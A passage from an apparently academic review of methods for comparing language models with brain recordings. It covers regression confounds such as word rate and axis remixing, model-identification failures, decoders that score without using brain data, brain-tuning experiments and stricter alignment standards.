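Word rate may have hidden some differences between layers. The main analysis added up the delayed responses to all the words, so every layer's features could reflect how many words the speaker had said. The nuisance regressors covered head movement and slow drift but not word rate, and the highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, where word rate is a strong predictor. An alternative analysis that averaged the words in each scan volume gave similar maps, but only for the last layer in English. The scores were also low, averaging at most 0.038 in any large brain network, which makes small differences between layers hard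 to detect. Repeating the comparison with word rate in the regression and several hundred words of context would test the hierarchical account more fairly.

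## What brain data can reveal about a language model

A good regression fit supports the claim that some information in a language model's vectors varies with brain activity. It does not establish that the model represents language as the brain does, even when a study has held out whole stories, controlled for word rate and position, and shown that features of meaning account for the fit. That stronger claim requires assuming that the model encodes this information in the same form as the brain, that most of what the model represents has a counterpart in the brain, and that the model uses the information instead of merely containing it. The fit can be good even if all three assumptions are false.

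### Different properties that go together

Even the weaker claim needs care, because a model and a brain area can track different properties that happen to be correlated. For example, language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains that words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model whose vectors encode the number of letters can predict activity in an area that tracks the sounds. When her group disrupted the word-length information in a text model, the model no longer predicted activity in the auditory cortex. She notes that they recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already understand that area fairly well.

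Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, give an example from vision. A popular benchmark ranks image-recognition networks by how well they predict activity in a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. Each picture in the benchmark shows an object on a random background. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the regression as usual, then tested it on 168 pairs of pictures. In one condition, the network's picture showed the same object from the same viewpoint as the monkey's, but on a different background. The variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks they tested.

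The monkeys' brains may well respond to backgrounds, in which case the networks predicted a real neural response. But a score that depends so heavily on backgrounds is a poor measure of how similarly networks and monkeys recognise objects.

### The same information on different axes

Now suppose the model and the brain area do track the same properties. A model's vector for each word has two entries, $a$ for how concrete the word is and $b$ for how common it is, and a voxel's response is $3a + b$. A second model stores the sum and the difference of these properties instead:

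$$p = a + b, \qquad q = a - b.$$

Since $3a + b = 2p + q$, a regression can weight the first model's entries by 3 and 1 and the second model's entries by 2 and 1. The predictions are then identical for every word, including new ones, although neither entry in the second model represents concreteness alone.

The same holds for vectors of any length. If $X$ is the table of features and $A$ is any invertible matrix that remixes its columns, then

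$$Xw = (XA)(A^{-1}w).$$

For any set of weights on the original features, there is a set of weights on the remixed features that makes the same predictions. Without a penalty on the weights, the two sets of features therefore fit equally well, so the fit cannot show whether the model's own entries correspond to anything in the brain.

Ridge regression changes this only partly, because some remixes leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged. If the second model divides $p$ and $q$ by $\sqrt{2}$, its weights become 2.83 and 1.41, whose squares add up to 10, as do those of 3 and 1. Ridge regression then makes the same predictions from both models.

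Rescaling does affect the score. If a model stores $b$ at a tenth of its original size, the regression needs a weight ten times as large, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. Ridge regression therefore uses $b$ much less, so its score depends on how prominent the information is in the vectors as well as on whether it is there. Standardising every entry beforehand would return $b$ to its original scale in this example, but would not help with information spread weakly over many entries.

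Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the penalty depends on the choice of axes. A voxel that responds only to $a$ needs one weight of 1 in the first model, but two weights of 0.71 in the rescaled second model, which add up to 1.41. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) uses lasso to limit how many of a vision model's units can be used to predict each neuron. In the first visual area of the cortex, a network with random weights predicted neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. A regression on all the units would have hidden most of this difference. The test is less direct for fMRI, because each voxel averages the activity of many neurons.

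### What the regression leaves out

Encoding accuracy measures how much of the brain's activity a model predicts, but not how much of the model has a counterpart in the brain. Suppose a model's vectors have 1,000 independent entries, and 50 of them fully determine the response of the language network. With enough data, the regression gives the other 950 entries weights close to zero, and the model scores as well as one that has only the 50. With limited data, the extra entries cause some overfitting, but ridge regression reduces it. Lepori and colleagues found that a small set of general features predicts voxels better than all the rest, which is consistent with a model like this.

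One remedy is to run the regression in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts each neuron from the model's units, then each unit from the neurons. In the example, the model would explain 100% of the variance in the brain, but the brain would explain only 5% of the variance in the model. The paper also repeats both calculations using only the 20% of units that the neurons predict best, and again using only the 20% they predict worst.

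With fMRI, a low score in the reverse direction would be ambiguous, because the brain might represent the other 950 properties in fine patterns of neural activity that a voxel averages out.

### Information present and information used

A linear readout can recover information from a network's vectors even if the network never uses that information. Suppose a model's next-word probabilities depend only on one entry of its vectors, $u$, while another entry, $v$, contains the number of letters in the current word. A regression could use $v$ to predict activity in the auditory cortex. Deleting $v$ would ruin that prediction without changing the next-word probabilities.

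Untrained networks are a real example, because they have not learned to do anything with the sentence position and length that their vectors contain.

Toneva's experiment showed that the fit in auditory cortex depended on word length. Testing whether the language model needs word length to predict text would require disrupting that information in the model and measuring its text predictions instead of the brain predictions. Similarly, a voxel's activity can vary with a property that no other brain area uses.

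### Whether the right model wins

Researchers often compare many models and treat the one with the best fit as the most brain-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such a comparison identifies the correct model when that model is already known. Their evidence comes from vision and human behaviour, with no brain recordings.

Avitan and Golan used a task in which people see three photographs of objects and choose the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation to the vectors of each of 20 vision networks, so that the similarities between pictures predicted 4.5 million human choices. Each fitted network could then be used to simulate a participant. They made its choices as variable as those of people, who agree with the majority of other participants about 68% of the time.

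They then generated new choices from one network and tested how well each of the 20 networks predicted them, fitting each network's transformation from scratch. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best. With a few thousand choices to learn from, it did so less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it did so less than 80% of the time (chance is 5%).

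The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, often won on choices that another network had generated. Giving every network the same number of dimensions did not help. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate fell to about 70%. Even the winner's general type of training, such as learning from labelled pictures or from captions, matched that of the network that generated the choices only 73.7% of the time.

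The networks that often lost on their own data were those whose vectors changed most when fitted to human choices. The effect of rescaling suggests why. If a network stores a property at a tenth of the size needed to match the human data, its transformation has to enlarge it. The artificial choices then depend strongly on that property, but the network must learn the enlargement again from limited data. A rival that already stores the property at full size has an advantage because it doesn't need to learn the enlargement. The penalty Avitan and Golan used adds to this advantage because it favours transformations that preserve a network's vectors, apart from their overall scale.

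A less flexible transformation makes the networks easier to tell apart but much worse at predicting human choices. With the most flexible one, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human data, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Avitan and Golan warn that their results do not show how serious the problem is for brain recordings, which provide many continuous measurements instead of a single choice. They recommend simulations with realistic noise for each kind of data. For language models, that could mean adding fMRI noise to one model's predicted brain activity and checking whether that model still fits the simulated data best. This test would be useful before anyone interprets small differences in fit between models of different sizes. Passing it would not be enough to justify those interpretations, because none of the candidate models generated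 the real brain data.

### When the language model supplies the answer

Decoding studies, which try to recover words from brain activity, have another problem. A language model can guess many words from the preceding text, so a decoder that contains one can score well without using the brain data.

Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, tested this with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They connected the recordings to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, by training added layers and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The decoder received the brain data and a few preceding words, then ranked the correct next word against 99 others. It put the correct word first 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

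When the researchers replaced the brain data with zeros, the score was still about 43%. When they kept the brain data and removed the preceding words, it fell to about zero. The language model had therefore produced the answers from the preceding words, even though the researchers had hidden half of the text during training to make the decoder rely on the brain data.

The correct word was among the top ten 54.29% of the time. Both percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 35 (15 and 19), so the test may have been too small to rule out a modest contribution from the brain data. But without the zeroed-input control, a decoder that used little or no information from the brain would have seemed successful. The simple baselines that match language models in encoding studies serve the same purpose.

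### Choosing sentences to change brain activity

Experiments can support claims that a correlation in existing recordings cannot. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used an encoding model to choose sentences that it predicted would produce unusually strong or weak brain responses, then tested those sentences on new people (*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*).

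The researchers first recorded brain activity in five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict the language network's average response to each sentence from GPT2-XL's vectors. On held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38. Next, they searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the low group included "We were sitting on the couch".

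In three new participants, the response was 85.7% stronger to the high group than to the original sentences, and 97.5% weaker to the low group. When four others read the sentences grouped by type, the differences were smaller but in the same direction, at 12.9% and 56.6%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Predicted and measured responses to individual sentences correlated at 0.43 in the three new participants, against an estimated maximum of 0.62. That is 69% of the maximum, or about 48% of the explainable variance.

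This design avoids several problems of ordinary encoding studies. All the sentences had six words and appeared in random order, so word count and neighbouring samples couldn't explain the result. Choosing GPT2-XL's best layer couldn't inflate the scores, because both the people and the selected sentences were new. The experiment shows that the encoding model can predict how brain responses change when researchers change the input, even for sentences more extreme than those used to fit it.

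In an exploratory test with two people, the researchers altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The sentences meant to raise activity increased it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not, probably because the altered sentences often resembled word lists, which the encoding model had not been fitted to.

Tuckute and colleagues also conclude that language models and the human language system "appear to arrive at a similar representational space". The experiment cannot support a claim that strong, because it predicted only one number per sentence, the response averaged over the whole language network. Vectors from BERT-large also predicted responses well, so the result is not specific to GPT2-XL. Encoding models based on surprisal alone did substantially worse, but the response was also related to several properties that people can rate, such as how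 easy a sentence is to picture and how common it seems. A few such ratings might be enough to choose effective sentences.

### Training models towards or away from the brain

Researchers can also change the language model through brain-tuning, which continues its training so that its vectors predict brain recordings better. According to Toneva, tuned models can predict brain activity in new people during new stories, using features that go beyond word length. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) also reports better generalisation.

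The most informative result may come from *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), which found that fine-tuning encoding models on fMRI improved their predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain surface. Electrodes don't record scanner drift or the slow blood response, so the fine-tuning must have strengthened something that both methods detect, which could be meaning but could also be sound or timing.

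Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity poorly. They attached a small readout that learned to predict fMRI responses from a model's vectors, while adjusting the model to make the readout fail. They also continued the model's ordinary training on text so that it would stay good at predicting words. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order.

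They did this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using brain recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from *The Moth*. They tested more than 200 language skills by training small classifiers to predict properties such as parts of speech from the models' vectors. Overall, the control models did better than the models trained away from the brain. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance on Harry Potter (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on *The Moth*, where the training had reduced the model's fit to the brain data less. Brain-tuned models did better than the controls in every setting, but not always better than the original models.

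Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their intervention does support the causal claim that training a model to lose its ability to predict these brain recordings also made linguistic information harder to read from its vectors. A correlation between brain scores and language scores could not have shown this.

But the scrambled control may be too weak. Scrambled images have no consistent relation to the text, so training with them can remove little information, while training with the real images can remove a lot. Any equally large loss of information might have harmed the classifiers just as much. A stricter control would remove something equally predictable that has no special connection with the brain.

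The classifiers also measure only what the vectors contain, and the model may not use all of it. The comparison included only participants for whom the training reduced the fit without a significant difference in word prediction, so the models had lost information that classifiers could use without becoming measurably worse at their main task. Adding information may also be harder than removing it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* reports GPT-2 results for eight readers of Harry Potter. Training away from the brain left the fit significantly below the control's for seven of them, while brain-tuning raised it significantly above the control's for only two.

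### Expert models with matched controls

Sourati and colleagues changed what a model specialises in and checked where in the brain the fit changed. They made six experts from each of three base models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and one for reasoning. They made each expert twice, once by prompting and once by training a small set of added weights (fine-tuning). They used maps from earlier fMRI research to match each expert to the brain regions linked with its domain.

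For each domain, they ranked the six experts by how much better each one predicted activity inside that domain's brain regions than outside them. If specialisation made no difference, the matching expert's average rank would be 3.5. With a prompted Llama model and the LeBel recordings, the matching expert came first or second in every case. The matching experts' average rank was better than chance in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12.

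The controls included untrained added weights, fine-tuning on a mixture of all six domains, prompts for irrelevant expertise such as restoring typewriters, and fine-tuning on text in pirate English. Fine-tuning on altered styles changed the vectors nearly four times as much as expert training, but the changes in fit did not correspond to the brain regions in the same way, so the content of the intervention mattered as well as its size.

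The six experts in each set processed the same story, so word rate and position are unlikely to explain why each did best in its own regions. This makes the result more informative than a high score for one model, but the effect is small. For the 49 English listeners to *The Little Prince*, the matching expert from the prompted Llama set had an average rank of about 3.1 out of six, and its correlation with activity in its own regions was only 0.0004 higher than that of the other experts. Accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed.

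The study supports the claim that directing a model towards a domain shifts its fit towards the matching brain regions, but it doesn't show that the model processes social or spatial content as those regions do. A prompt may make some existing information more prominent in the vectors, so that less of it would be lost to the ridge penalty and to the reduction of the features before fitting. With the Qwen model, a bare list of keywords worked at least as well as the expert prompt on both story datasets. Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialisation amplifies structure the model already has.

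### Stricter standards

Some researchers want claims of alignment to pass several tests at once. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a standard called L-PACT, with four main requirements:

- The model's features must predict brain activity better than nuisance features and strong controls, such as the same features shifted in time.
- The pattern of their relations to different recording sites must resemble the pattern of relations among the sites themselves.
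- Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of others.
- The scores must be high enough relative to the reliability of the recordings.

Jia applied L-PACT to six small language models, using already processed electrode and magnetic recordings from earlier studies. All 146 final comparisons failed, and 134 of them came from a single magnetic dataset. An artificial signal that Jia added to simulated data met all four requirements, so it is possible in principle to pass.

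The failures are still weak evidence against alignment. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons at the prediction stage had a positive correlation with brain activity, so there was little to test against the later requirements. Jia also tested the second requirement with a brain recording in place of the language model. A recording from another session passed in one electrode dataset, but recordings from other people failed in the podcast data, so a language model could hardly be expected to pass there.

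The all-or-nothing rule also makes failure more likely, because a model must meet the four requirements and two further conditions, on controls and replication. If a brain-like model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the six, it would meet all of them only 26% of the time. Jia acknowledges that the rule gives up sensitivity to make a pass easier to interpret, and that strong controls can absorb some genuine responses to language.

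Other proposals produce graded results. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), an fMRI study of vision, identifies the dimensions of a person's brain response that recur when the person sees the same images again. It then measures how well a model recovers each dimension, compared with how well another person's brain does. This can reveal a model that has a good average score because it predicts a few dimensions very well, even though it misses others that people share.

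*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses remixing more directly by limiting the regression to the kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's, and applying it in both directions. If two brains match without an arbitrary remix of their neurons, then the ordinary score of a model that needs one overstates how much the model is like a brain. Using either method for language would require several people to hear the same story, and the first would require them to hear it more than once.

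### Claims that need interventions on the model

Interpretability researchers study what the features inside a network represent and do. Brain data provide evidence about some of their claims but cannot settle others.

| Claim about a feature | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model's vectors contain it | A readout that works on new text |
| It helps predict a brain area | Better predictions than word rate, position and other features give |
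| The fit in that area depends on it | A loss of fit after removing it from the vectors and refitting the regression |
| The model uses it to predict text | A change in the output after changing the feature inside the running model |
| The brain uses it in the same way | Matching effects of interventions on the model and the brain |

Gemma's feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships helped Lepori and colleagues predict voxels tuned to abstract meaning. To find out whether Gemma uses this feature, researchers could set it to zero while the model processes a conversation about a break-up, and measure how the next-word probabilities change. They would also need to remove other features of similar size for comparison, because removing almost any feature could disrupt the model somewhat. If the probabilities didn't change, the feature might be unused, or the model might have the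 same information elsewhere.

L-PACT's third requirement doesn't replace this experiment, because removing information from the features given to the regression shows what the brain prediction depends on, not what the language model depends on. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), which examines a network that predicts activity in the mouse visual system, similarly argues that researchers must look inside such a network before basing hypotheses about the brain on it.

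Safety depends on how a language model uses its information, and two models with the same brain score can use the same information differently. A brain score alone is therefore not enough to establish the suggestion, cited by Merlin and Toneva, that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy.

However, brain data can suggest where to intervene in a model. Sourati and colleagues found that the spatial expert matched its brain regions when they created it by prompting, but performed at chance when they used fine-tuning. Behavioural tests did not reveal this difference, because both methods produced clearly specialised spatial experts. Researchers could look for spatial features that the prompt strengthens and fine-tuning does not, then change those features to see whether the model's answers about places change.
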